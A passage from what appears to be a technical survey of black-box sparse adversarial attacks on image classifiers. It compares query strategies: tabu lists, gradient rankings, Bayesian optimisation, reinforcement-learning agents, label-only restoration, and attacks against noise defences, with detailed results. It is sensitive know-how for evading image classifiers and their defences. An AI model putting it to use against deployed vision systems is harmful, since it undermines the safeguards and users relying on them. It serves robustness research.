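| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 8.7% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse attacks | 3.5% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

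Without the list, the attack lost 1.1 to 2.0 points on the three ImageNet networks where the proposals were most concentrated, and nothing on the other two. It lost at most 0.4 points on four more CIFAR-10 networks, where proposals are spread widely. These results fit the idea that banning repeats helps mainly when an attack would otherwise keep proposing the same pixels.

The last network in the table doesn't fit, because its additions are spread widely and yet removing the tabu list made the attack 4.0 points worse. The reason is probably the choice of pixels to drop. On this network, the ranking of those pixels is worse than chance, and following it closely halves the estimated acceptance rate, from 2.6% to 1.3%. Without a tabu list, GRS would keep proposing to drop some of its most valuable pixels, whereas the list forces it to try others. This doesn't explain why GRS left 3.4 points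 fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS on this network, even though the gradient ranks both the pixels to add and the pixels to drop worse than chance. The researchers list this as an open question.

GRS restarts its list after every accepted swap because the gradient has changed. Other attacks also discard old results. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, mentions a 2024 pixel attack built on "remember-and-forget processes". An attack that records measured effects could probably keep its bans for longer. The effects of single swaps are nearly additive, so one accepted swap shouldn't change the effect of most other pixels by much.

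### Pixels in the set and pixels outside it

GRS follows one ranking closely and the other loosely because the two aren't equally reliable on ImageNet. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and the real effects of adding or removing pixels.

| ImageNet network | Pixels in the changed set | Pixels outside it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 0.64 | 0.07 |
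| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| XCiT-S12 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.43 | −0.17 |

The gradient therefore indicates fairly well which pixels in the set contribute most, but gives almost no indication of which new pixels would help. A likely explanation is that the 50 pixels in the set have survived a selection and differ clearly in what they contribute, while most of the 50,126 outside it have effects close to zero, which are hard to rank. The size of the change can't explain the difference, because removing a pixel is as large a change as adding one.

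The better ranking is worth following closely. On the four adversarially trained networks, the pixels that GRS would drop contributed 35% to 37% less than random pixels at T = 1, but only 13% to 14% less at T = 4. With blind additions, following the drop ranking closely raised the estimated share of accepted swaps by 27% to 52%.

The asymmetry doesn't hold for every network. The ranking of pixels in the set was the more reliable one on five of nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and the less reliable one on the other four. On two of those four, its correlation was only 0.07.

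### What carries over to a black box

A black-box attacker has no gradient, so the temperatures and the misleading top of the add ranking don't apply directly. The closest tests of the tabu list in a black-box setting are the two versions that chose which pixels to add without the gradient, although both still used it to choose colours and which pixels to drop. The list made no difference on the Salman network and changed the result for one image in 500 on the Wong network. A small effect is expected when an attack chooses new pixels at random, because fifty random draws from 50,126 pixels have only a 2.4% chance of containing any repeat.

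Keeping a list of the pixels it has already dropped wouldn't help a blind attack much either. In the additive model with k = 20 and nine helpful pixels held, an attack that chooses pixels to drop at random has a 36.5% chance of another gain within 20 queries. Never dropping the same pixel twice during those queries raises the chance to 36.8%.

The warning about rankings is more likely to carry over, because black-box attacks can also rank pixels. GreedyPixel, for example, does so using a substitute model. A ranking based on queries wouldn't share the gradient's errors about large changes, since the attacker would have measured those changes directly. But it could still become outdated as the image changes, or place a pixel too low after one try in the wrong colour. An attack that always followed the ranking closely couldn't correct such mistakes.

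The lesson about pixels already in the set may be the most useful one for a black-box attacker, because there are so few of them. With k = 50, the attacker can measure each pixel's contribution by restoring that pixel alone and reading the margin. This takes 50 queries, or 0.5% of the usual limit, whereas measuring every pixel outside the set in one colour would take 50,126.

The attacker may not need the extra queries. On the Wong network, removing a random pixel from the set raised the margin by 0.061 on average, while adding an outside pixel from below the top 0.1% raised it by only 0.006. So when a single swap fails, most of the rise in the margin usually comes from the dropped pixel, and the rise gives a rough estimate of that pixel's effect. Some outside pixels also have a real effect, which adds error to each estimate, but the errors would average out over several estimates for the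 same pixel.

With k = 50, Sparse-RS begins swapping single pixels at query 1,000, and every 500 swaps would measure the effect of removing each pixel in the set about ten times. Sparse-RS discards these measurements, and BruSLeAttack records only whether the loss fell, so neither attack distinguishes a pixel whose removal barely raised the margin from one whose removal undid most of the progress.

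The table of versions gives some idea of the possible gain. With blind additions and no tabu list, using the ranking instead of chance to choose which pixels to drop reduced the share of images left unbroken by 1.0 and 1.2 points. The gradient ranking in that test had a correlation of about 0.65 with the truth, so direct measurements might do better. But a black-box attack also has to guess its colours, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain would remain.

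Choosing new pixels more carefully seems to offer little gain, even with a gradient. On five CIFAR-10 networks, an earlier version of GRS left only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images unbroken when it chose the pixels to swap in and out at random instead of by rank. Replacing its gradient-based colours with random ones had a larger effect, leaving 0.9 to 2.5 points more unbroken.

### The missing experiment

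No published black-box study appears to vary the share of queries that goes to unseen pixels while holding the swap size, the colours and the acceptance rule fixed. The closest test on images is Croce and colleagues' comparison of moving a patch with repainting it, which doesn't apply directly to scattered pixels.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) varies the length of an exploration phase, but the attack explores wrong classes instead of pixels. The attack starts without a target and commits to one wrong class after T steps. On ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 96% of images when it committed immediately and on 99% when it committed after five steps. With a limit of 15,000 queries, any wait from 5 to 500 steps worked about equally well.

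Such a short exploration phase is enough for classes because every query returns every class's score, so the attacker can compare them from the start. But the attacker learns nothing from a query about the pixels it leaves unchanged.

An experiment on unseen pixels would also need a different design for each image size. On an ImageNet photograph, blind single swaps already bring in an unseen pixel about 91% of the time over a full run, so researchers could learn more by lowering that share than by raising it. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attack that always chose unseen pixels would run out after about 1,000 single swaps. Researchers could therefore vary the share freely only in the first tenth of a 10,000-query run. After that, they would have to compare pixels by how often, and in which colours, the attack had already tried them.

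## Can results on tested pixels predict which untested ones to try?

Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack get information about a pixel only by altering it. If similar pixels had similar effects, each query would also provide information about untested pixels, and the attack could explore where it is more likely to succeed.

Predicting which untested pixels are helpful could save far more queries than keeping a record of tested ones. In the earlier additive model, where ten of the 20 changed pixels must be helpful, a perfect record of tested pixels cuts the average from about 300 queries to just under 200. A prediction that made each new pixel twice as likely to be helpful would cut it from 300 to 150. With a perfect prediction, the attack would need only about 13 queries, because it would wait only until it happened to drop a useless pixel each time. The actual saving depends on how well the effect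 of one pixel predicts the effect of another.

### More queries for regions that have changed

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, predicted that the parts of the image that have changed most so far are worth changing further. Their attack may alter the whole image but is designed to keep the total change small. It picks 128 colour values at a time, estimates the gradient for each with two queries, and adjusts them. On photographs it first searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 cells, which it stretches over the whole image, and later moves to grids of 64 by 64 and 128 by 128.

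On the two finer grids, ZOO no longer picks values uniformly. It divides the image into regions, finds the largest change it has made in each, and picks new values from each region with probability proportional to that change. Chen and colleagues call this importance sampling. They expect pixels near the main object to matter more than pixels in the corners.

Because the rule sends more queries to regions that have already changed a lot, those regions keep changing while the others receive almost no queries, even if changing them would help the attack. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by not applying the rule on the coarse grid, so the attack explores the whole image before it starts to favour some regions.

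They measured the benefit on a single difficult image, a bagel that the attack had to turn into a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227 with importance sampling and at iteration 17,403 without it. At 256 queries per iteration, that is about 3.9 million queries instead of 4.5 million. Removing the coarse-to-fine grids had a larger effect on this image than removing importance sampling, since the attack then did not succeed within 20,000 iterations.

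### Bandits and expected improvement

The standard model of choosing between known and unknown options is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at an unknown average rate, and a player with a limited number of coins must choose between the arm that has paid best so far and arms that might pay more. In an image attack, an arm can be a pixel or a region, and the reward is the drop in the margin.

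Bayesian optimisation adds a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the values of untried options from the results of tried ones. For each option, the model gives a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. Similar options get similar predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the tested options. An acquisition rule combines μ and σ into one score, and the attack queries the option with the highest score.

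The most common rule in the attacks below is expected improvement (EI):

EI = (μ − b) · Φ(γ) + σ · φ(γ), with γ = (μ − b) / σ

Here b is the best result so far, φ(γ) is the height of the standard bell curve at γ, and Φ(γ) is the area under the curve to the left of γ. EI is the average amount by which the option would improve on b, counting any result below b as zero improvement.

Suppose an attack has divided an image into three regions, and its best single change so far lowered the margin by 0.10.

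| Region | History | μ | σ | γ | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tested often, good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| B | Never tested | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.0158 |
| C | Tested often, poor | 0.02 | 0.01 | −8 | 0.0000 |

The attack queries region B, although the model's predicted drop is smaller there than in A. Region A will almost certainly produce another drop of about 0.10 and can't produce a much larger one. Region B has a 31% chance of producing a drop larger than 0.10, and those larger drops exceed 0.10 by about 0.05 on average. The prediction for region C is as certain as the one for A, but the predicted drop is too small to justify a query.

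If the query in region B lowers the margin by only 0.03, the model might reduce μ there to 0.03 and σ to 0.01. B's EI then drops to almost zero, and the attack queries region A next. Under this rule, a region's uncertainty attracts queries only until the model has a good estimate of how much changes there lower the margin.

### Why the usual guarantees don't carry over

Under well-known bandit rules, the player's total loss compared with always playing the best arm provably grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays. An image attack breaks the assumptions behind this result in several ways.

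The guarantee assumes that each arm keeps the same average payout. But a pixel's effect can change whenever the attack alters other pixels, so a result from query 100 may no longer hold by query 900. An arm also becomes useless once the attack has accepted it, because setting a pixel to the same colour again changes nothing.

The guarantee also concerns the sum of all payouts, whereas only the final image counts in an attack. A run with 999 useless queries and a success on the last one is better than a run that improves steadily but ends at a margin of 0.02 without succeeding. Some bandit methods aim only to identify the best arm by the end, but an attack needs a good combination of pixels, and the pixels that are best individually may not form the best combination.

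The number of arms is a more basic obstacle. Standard rules start by playing every arm once, which on an ImageNet photograph requires the kind of full survey that made CornerSearch use so many queries. An attack limited to 10,000 queries therefore needs fewer arms or a way to learn about several arms from one query.

### CorrAttack

*CORRATTACK* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) did both. The attack may change every colour value, by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its arms are square blocks of one colour channel. With blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, a photograph has 147 arms. When no arm looks promising any more, the attack splits each block into four, which gives 588 arms, then 2,352, and so on down to blocks of 2 by 2.

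The stronger of CorrAttack's two versions starts by raising or lowering each block by 0.05 at random. Each step flips one block from raised to lowered or back, and the attack keeps the flip only if the loss improves. To choose the block, it fits a Gaussian process to its recent results. The model's inputs are each block's row, column, colour channel and a one-number summary of the picture inside it. This makes the choice a contextual bandit problem, in which the player sees some features of each arm before choosing.

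The effect of changing a block drifts during the attack, so CorrAttack discards results that may be out of date. At each block size, it limits the number of stored results to 9% of the number of blocks, dropping the oldest first. When it accepts a flip, it also deletes the results for blocks close to the flipped one. Huang and colleagues show an example in which changing one block altered the effects of its neighbours but hardly altered those of blocks elsewhere in the image. They attribute this to the structure of convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping windows.

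Expected improvement rewards a candidate only for beating the best result so far, but an attack can also use the second- and third-largest drops. CorrAttack largely avoids this problem because, after a small initial sample, its pseudocode stores only the flips that the attack rejected. The value b is therefore often the best of a set of poor results, and a block can score well without matching the attack's largest past gain.

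Within a limit of 10,000 queries, CorrAttack did much better than Parsimonious, an earlier attack that searches similar blocks greedily but has no predictive model:

| Network and goal | Parsimonious: success rate | Parsimonious: average queries | CorrAttack: success rate | CorrAttack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 100% | 365 | 100% | 130 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 99.7% | 432 | 100% | 150 |
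| VGG-16, targeted | 76.3% | 3,229 | 98.1% | 2,191 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 64.9% | 3,403 | 96.4% | 2,531 |
| Adversarially trained network, untargeted | 73.4% | 1,529 | 79.2% | 1,036 |

A block's position seems to provide most of the useful information. Without the summary of the picture, the targeted attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded on 95.9% of images.

Huang and colleagues didn't test a version that chooses its blocks at random, so it is less clear how much of the gain comes from prediction. Their second version suggests that the type of move also matters. It uses the same kind of model but tests each block in both directions and takes smaller steps. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, it needed 419 queries on average, about as many as Parsimonious.

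Huang and colleagues also left out Square Attack, which changes random squares without making predictions. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) includes Square Attack's published figures in a later comparison. The paper's own method, consensus-based optimisation, keeps 50 candidate images and moves them towards a weighted average of the best ones, with some random noise. The next table combines the two comparisons for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, all with the same limits on queries and colour changes. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images.

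| Attack | What it changes | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | Blocks | 432 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | Coarse grid | 250 |
| CorrAttack | Blocks chosen by prediction | 150 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | Random squares | 96 |
| Square Attack | Random squares | 73 |

The attacks ran on different sets of images, so small differences between them are unreliable, but Square Attack needed half as many queries as CorrAttack. Consensus-based optimisation also improved greatly when it switched to squares. Choosing a good shape apparently saved more queries here than making good predictions did. An attack that predicted where to place its squares might need even fewer queries.

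### Attacks for 200 queries

Bayesian optimisation is most attractive when queries are very scarce. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) presents Bayes-Attack, which is designed for limits of 100 to 200 queries. It models the whole change to the image at once, instead of one block at a time. To make this feasible, it searches for a coarse pattern of 48 to 972 numbers and enlarges it to the size of the image. The attack first queries five random patterns, fits a Gaussian process to the results, and then chooses each new pattern by expected improvement.

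Shukla and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with 200 queries and again allowed each colour value to change by at most 0.05. The last column shows the attack from *Prior Convictions*, which estimates gradients using a bandit method.

| Network | Bayes-Attack | Parsimonious | Bandit gradient estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| Inception v3 | 81.6% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
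| VGG-16 | 63.0% | 60.2% | 62.1% |

Bayes-Attack had the highest success rate on all three networks, although only clearly so on Inception v3. Beyond 1,000 queries, both rivals overtook it.

Successful attacks took a median of six queries on every network. The first five queries were random, so at least half the successes came no later than the first pattern the model chose. Five results give a model little information about a pattern with hundreds of numbers. Many of these images would probably have been misclassified under almost any coarse pattern of this strength, so the early successes are weak evidence that prediction helps.

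Shukla and colleagues also tried other acquisition rules and found that they worked equally well. One always picks the pattern with the best prediction and ignores uncertainty, so it never explores on purpose. They give no figures for this comparison, but if the result is right, the rule's balance between exploration and exploitation hardly mattered in attacks this short.

Computing time limits this approach to short attacks. Huang and colleagues found that Bayes-Attack took 1.6 seconds per query after 150 to 200 queries and 10.5 seconds after 800 to 1,000, because its model uses every earlier result. CorrAttack still took about 0.1 seconds per query after 10,000. It can discard old results because each one concerns a single block, whereas in Bayes-Attack every result involves the whole image. In attacks on ResNet-50 using 20 images, both methods succeeded every time, with CorrAttack averaging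 96 queries and Bayes-Attack 254.

### From blocks to single pixels

CorrAttack and Bayes-Attack both rely on neighbouring areas having similar effects. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each of which averages the effects of 64 pixels. They also rely on small changes. In their approximation, a block's effect grows in proportion to the step size, but how much that effect shifts when another block changes grows with the square of the step size, so halving the step halves the effect and cuts the shift to a quarter.

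A pixel-limited attack has neither advantage. It alters scattered single pixels, so nothing averages out, and it sets them to extreme colours, which can change a colour value by up to 1, compared with 0.1 for a flip in CorrAttack. The near-additive effects measured for single swaps suggest that the drift from each may still be small. But they don't show that a pixel resembles its neighbours, and without that resemblance an attack can't predict an untested pixel's effect from its position.

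Direct tests of prediction under a pixel limit are rare. Vo and colleagues compared BruSLeAttack with CASMOPOLITAN, a general Bayesian optimiser for choices among categories, such as which pixel to alter. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries per image. Such a low limit should favour Bayesian optimisation, but BruSLeAttack did better, even though it doesn't use results on one pixel to predict results on others. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the test doesn't rule out that a model built specifically for pixels could help.

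The one-pixel attack is an extreme case, in which the attacker may change only one pixel and has to find both its position and its new colour. Roith and colleagues write that the loss in this problem exhibits "only weak structures", and they credit this remark to the researchers who introduced the attack. They illustrate it with a map of how the loss varies with the pixel's position in one attack on one image.

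Their comparison of search methods is more informative. It used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed up to 10,000 queries for Inception v3 and VGG-16, and up to 40,000 for AlexNet, an older network. The table gives the success rates.

| Search method | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates a gradient around one candidate | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Makes random moves from one candidate | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
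| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |

Following the slope of the loss worked worst, as expected if a small shift in position or colour reveals little about where to go next. The random moves rarely succeeded unless they did so early. On the first two networks, their successes took about 30 queries on average, and thousands of further queries produced almost no more.

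The last two methods work with many candidates at once. Differential evolution, for example, creates new candidates by combining old ones. These methods were about two to three times as successful as the random moves from one candidate. Perhaps the loss has some larger-scale structure that they can use, or perhaps they simply try pixels in more parts of the image. A random search would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. With eight extreme colours, 10,000 random guesses would cover about 2.5% of the 401,408 possible one-pixel changes.

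Even if results on tested pixels do little to predict which untested ones will work in a one-pixel attack, they may be more useful when the attack can change k = 50 pixels. A one-pixel attack has to cross the decision boundary with a single change. A larger attack can also combine changes that each reduce the margin modestly, and those reductions might follow a more regular pattern across the image.

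### An agent that remembers and forgets

Reinforcement learning can also be used to learn where to look. In 2024, Song, Ko and Jung introduced RFPAR, the attack with "remember-and-forget processes" mentioned earlier. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A small neural network, the agent, receives the image and proposes pixels to change and their new colours. The attack queries the classifier with the changed image, computes a reward from the output, and adjusts the agent to make high-reward proposals more likely. The agent draws positions from a bell-shaped distribution over the image, so shifting this distribution towards a pixel that worked also makes the agent more likely to try untested pixels nearby.

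The attack stores the best image that the agent has found. Once the rewards stop improving, the attack restarts from this image and resets the agent, which loses everything it has learned about promising positions. Like CorrAttack's deletion of old results, the reset discards information from the previous image that may mislead the agent on the new one. The reset also makes the attack explore again. GRS clears its tabu list for a similar reason, although that list only blocks repeats and makes no predictions.

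Song and colleagues applied RFPAR to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They adapted the attack to use only the predicted labels and limited it to 1,000 queries and about 5% of the pixels. They say RFPAR tends to concentrate its queries on a few regions that are easy to fool and neglect the rest of the image. Their own attack, SegPAR, gives the agent a separate crop of the image for each class the network predicts, such as "road" or "person", which forces it to spread its queries. With the same reward, SegPAR damaged the predictions for most classes faster than RFPAR did.

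This is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. A segmentation attack has to cause errors all over the image, so neglecting a region directly reduces the damage it does. An attack on a classifier only has to make it mislabel the image as a whole, and perturbing one weak region may be enough.

The same tests also compared RFPAR with an adapted version of Sparse-RS, which picks pixels at random. They measured mean intersection over union, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, so a lower value means a stronger attack. With the standard reward, Sparse-RS did better in four of six tests and RFPAR in one. They tied in the sixth, where both reduced the PSPNet network's overlap on Cityscapes street scenes from 0.793 to 0.153. Sparse-RS changed slightly more pixels, about 4.85% of the image compared with 3.9% to 4.6% for RFPAR, but RFPAR still gained no visible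 advantage over random selection by learning which pixels to change.

### Larger shapes, fewer options

Limiting an attack's options can also reduce the need for prediction. The STROKE attack by Gupta and colleagues does this by using thin strips, each a filled rectangle described by its centre, angle, length, width and colour. In untargeted attacks limited to about 1% of a photograph, or about 500 pixels, the strips are 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so around 21 of them cover the permitted area.

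There are about 10¹²¹⁵ ways to choose 500 separate pixels from a photograph, and only about 10¹¹² ways to place 21 strips if each can take any of 36 directions. Both are too many for any attack to search, but exploring with strips takes far fewer queries. A query with one new strip tests 24 pixels together, so about 2,100 queries would cover the whole photograph with strips laid side by side, compared with 50,176 queries for single pixels.

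STROKE explores first and refines later. It tries 25 random strips, keeps the best one, and repeats this until it reaches its area limit, which takes about 525 queries at the 1% setting. It then removes one strip at a time, tries 25 random replacements, and accepts only improvements. It never predicts where a strip should go. Its area limit is also looser than that of a pixel-limited attack, because it switches to refinement when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches the threshold, so some images may exceed it.

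Gupta and colleagues compared STROKE with IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches and so has far more shapes to choose from. With 10,000 queries and 1% of the image, STROKE succeeded on 71.8% of targeted attacks on VGG-16 and 69.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 27.6% and 30.6% for IMPACT. On ResNet-50, IMPACT did better, at 38.4% to STROKE's 31.8%, so having fewer shapes to choose from isn't always better.

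The shapes also require changing more pixels. The next table compares STROKE's untargeted results with the earlier ones for Sparse-RS. Both attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries, and each failure counts as the full limit. The two groups used different images.

| Attack | Pixels changed | VGG-16: success rate | VGG-16: average queries | ResNet-50: success rate | ResNet-50: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
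| STROKE | About 500 | 100% | 231 | 92.8% | 1,469 |
| Sparse-RS | 50 | 97.4% | 745 | 94.6% | 1,187 |
| Sparse-RS | 150 | 100% | 193 | 100% | 365 |

On ResNet-50, STROKE needed about ten times as many pixels as Sparse-RS to do roughly as well. With 150 scattered pixels, Sparse-RS did better than STROKE on ResNet-50 and about as well on VGG-16. A strip probably includes many pixels that contribute little, and the attack can't drop them without dropping the whole strip. Strips therefore suit an attacker who wants marks that look like scratches better than one who has to change as few pixels as possible.

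The image itself can suggest which pixels belong together, without any queries. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The attack can change the whole image slightly. It starts with a few large areas and moves on to many small ones. It flips the change in each area once, in random order, and keeps the flips that don't make the loss worse.

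On 19 ImageNet networks, most adversarially trained, Superpixel Attack beat the best of four earlier attacks by an average of 1.65 percentage points after 100 queries and 2.10 points after 1,000. The earlier attacks used squares or other rectangles. Oe and colleagues also tested different areas on one network with the same search, and found that compact areas with little colour variation worked best.

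This grouping is of little use under a tight pixel limit. After 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack has divided each colour channel into about 256 areas, averaging 196 pixels each. An attack with k = 50 couldn't change every pixel in an area that size.

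## What if the classifier returns only a label, or distorted scores?

The attacker needs accurate margins to record the effects of tested pixels and predict those of untested ones. But a classifier may return only the predicted class, or its operator may add noise to the scores or alter them on purpose. In each case the attacker learns less from a query, and this affects which pixels are worth trying and which are worth keeping.

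### Starting from an error

In the sixteen-pixel example, an attacker with scores could find pixels 3 and 12, the only pair that fools the classifier, within eight queries. With labels only, every query before the right pair returns the same correct class, so the attacker can't tell that pixel 12 is more useful than pixel 1. Eight different pairs chosen at random from the 120 possible pairs would include the right one only 6.7% of the time.

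This is why label-only attacks start with an image that already fools the classifier and restore pixels in it. Vo and colleagues note that for a targeted attack, the attacker must start with an image of the target class.

In the example, turning all 16 pixels white brings the margin to −0.15, so the classifier makes a mistake. The attack can then restore pixels in groups that get smaller:

| Queries | Group size | Restorations kept | Restorations undone | White pixels left |
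|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 5–8, 13–16 | 1–4, 9–12 | 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | 1–2, 9–10 | 3–4, 11–12 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 4, 11 | 3, 12 | 2 |

Restoring pixels in groups takes 12 queries, compared with 16 for restoring them one at a time. But after eight queries, the grouped attack still has four white pixels, twice as many as the limit allows.

The starting image alters nearly all the pixels, so such a search has few new ones left to try. Exploration instead means testing untested restorations. The number of pixels restored together plays the same role as q in a swap. Restoring a large group can remove many unnecessary changes with one query, but it fails if the misclassification depends on even one of them.

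### Pointwise and SparseEvo

The simplest attack of this kind is Pointwise, introduced by Schott and colleagues in 2019. It tests restorations greedily and keeps each one that leaves the label wrong. Small restorations are too slow for photographs. Restoring one pixel per query would take at least 49,674 queries to reduce the changed pixels in an ImageNet photograph from 100% to 1%.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, which needs far fewer queries. It stores each candidate as a mask of the pixels still changed, and an evolutionary search combines masks to produce new ones with fewer changed pixels.

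A search built for labels doesn't necessarily benefit from scores. When Vo and colleagues developed BruSLeAttack, they also gave SparseEvo access to the scores and made it minimise the loss. This version never found an adversarial image with fewer than half the pixels changed. Another version, with fixed random colours and a modified way of combining masks, succeeded on 68.8% of targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 20 pixels and 500 queries, compared with 90.2% for BruSLeAttack.

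### RLGPA plans the restorations

RLGPA, an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026, chooses how much to restore at once and in what order. It treats the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so a photograph has 150,528 values to restore. Each query tests one group, which contains about 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of the values still changed. At 0.2%, a group has about 300 values when the whole photograph is changed and four when 1% of it is.

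RLGPA can start its tests with the values that differ least from the original, with random groups that differ most on average, or with groups that have the best record in earlier tests. These three orders, combined with the group sizes, give seven possible actions. A small neural network chooses among them based on the share of values still changed, the queries left and the results of recent actions. After at most 32 queries, the attack forms new groups and the network chooses again. The network learns which choices restore the most, and it keeps what it has learned for the next image.

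The record gives each value the score

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

where s is the number of successful tests that included the value and f the number of failed ones. But a successful test restores the value for good, so every value still in the changed set has s = 0. Its score is just 1 / (f + 2), which is 0.50 before any failure, 0.33 after one and 0.25 after two. The record therefore sends the attack to the values with the fewest failures, much as BruSLeAttack's record favours unseen pixels. It also has the same weakness, since one essential value gives everything else in its group a failure.

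Zhou and colleagues compared the three attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each goal. An attack succeeded if it fooled the classifier while changing no more than the given share of the image.

| Goal and images | Share changed | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 200 | 91.0% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 500 | 96.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
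| Untargeted, ImageNet | 1% | 2,000 | 68.0% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Untargeted, ImageNet | 1% | 5,000 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.0% | 90.0% | 24.0% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,000 | 11.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 1% | 10,000 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 45.5% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 1% | 20,000 | 0.0% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

RLGPA did best in every row except the targeted CIFAR-10 attack with 1,000 queries, where SparseEvo was far ahead. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the network is still learning from image to image. The group sizes are another likely cause. Even with the largest groups and no failed tests, RLGPA would need nearly 600 queries to get from a fully changed CIFAR-10 image to the 5% mark, so 1,000 queries leave little room for failures.

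These results also show roughly how much scores help an attack. On ResNet-50, RLGPA's targeted attack succeeded on 27.0% of images with 10,000 queries and 75.5% with 20,000, changing at most 0.5% of each image. BruSLeAttack, which uses scores, succeeded on 82.7% with 10,000 queries while changing only 0.4% of the pixels. The two tests used different images.

### Order matters more than group size

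Planning the group size contributed little to RLGPA's success. In targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 2,000 queries, the full attack left a median of 24.5 values changed. The median was 25.5 when the attack used the middle group size throughout and 26.5 when it chose sizes at random, and neither difference was statistically significant. Forming new groups mattered much more, since the median rose to 128 when the attack kept its first grouping for the whole run.

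The record helped mainly towards the end. Once 8% or less of the original changes remained, ordering by the record at the middle group size restored 0.46 values per query, compared with 0.04 when starting with the smallest changes and 0.10 when starting with the largest. Without the record, the median rose only to 30, but the mean rose from 36 to 79, so the record helped most on hard images.

A version that always used the record, with the middle group size, did about as well as the full attack, leaving a median of 25.5 values. After the network had practised on 40 images, the median on 20 separate test images fell from 165 to 23. But on these images, the trained network didn't significantly improve on one well-chosen fixed rule.

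### How noise can lock in a bad pixel

A label-only attacker gets little information from each query, but that information is usually correct. Noisy scores are more informative but less reliable. Random noise defence, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a little random noise to every image before the network classifies it, so the same image gets a slightly different margin each time.

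Suppose an attack starts from an image with a true margin of 0.30 and tries four new pixels, one at a time. Pixel A would raise the margin by 0.01, while pixels B, C and D would lower it by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04. Each would replace a different pixel that has no effect on the margin.

| Pixel tried | True margin | Noise | Margin read | Best reading so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.26 | 0.30 | Keep |
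| B | 0.28 | +0.01 | 0.29 | 0.26 | Reject |
| C | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.26 | Reject |
| D | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 | Reject |

Without noise, greedy acceptance would have rejected A, kept the other three and reached 0.21. With noise, the attack keeps the only harmful pixel and stays at 0.31. The false reading causes more trouble than pixel A itself, because every later proposal, even a swap that removes A, has to beat 0.26.

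The attacker could query each image several times and average the results, but this uses up queries quickly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, an attacker who compares single readings of two images will get the sign of a true gain of 0.03 wrong about 34% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each image reduces this to 9%, but it also cuts the proposals in a 10,000-query run from 10,000 to 1,000. With single swaps, the attacker could then try at most 1,000 new pixels, less than 2% of an ImageNet photograph.

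Measuring only the current best image again may even hurt the search. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that a simple random search on a standard test problem does much better if it never measures a solution again, even when a constant fraction of measurements are wrong. After a false gain, a solution whose true score matches the false one is usually nearby, and the search can still find it. If the search measures its current solution again, that solution may look worse than it is, and the search then easily accepts a worse one. The paper argues that this reasoning extends beyond its test problem, but it doesn't cover image attacks.

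### Random noise on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues ran Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack against random noise defence. They used 500 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly and allowed 5,000 queries. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack.

| Pixels changed | No defence: Sparse-RS | No defence: BruSLeAttack | Noise: Sparse-RS | Noise: BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 33.6% | 24.0% | 90.8% | 85.0% |
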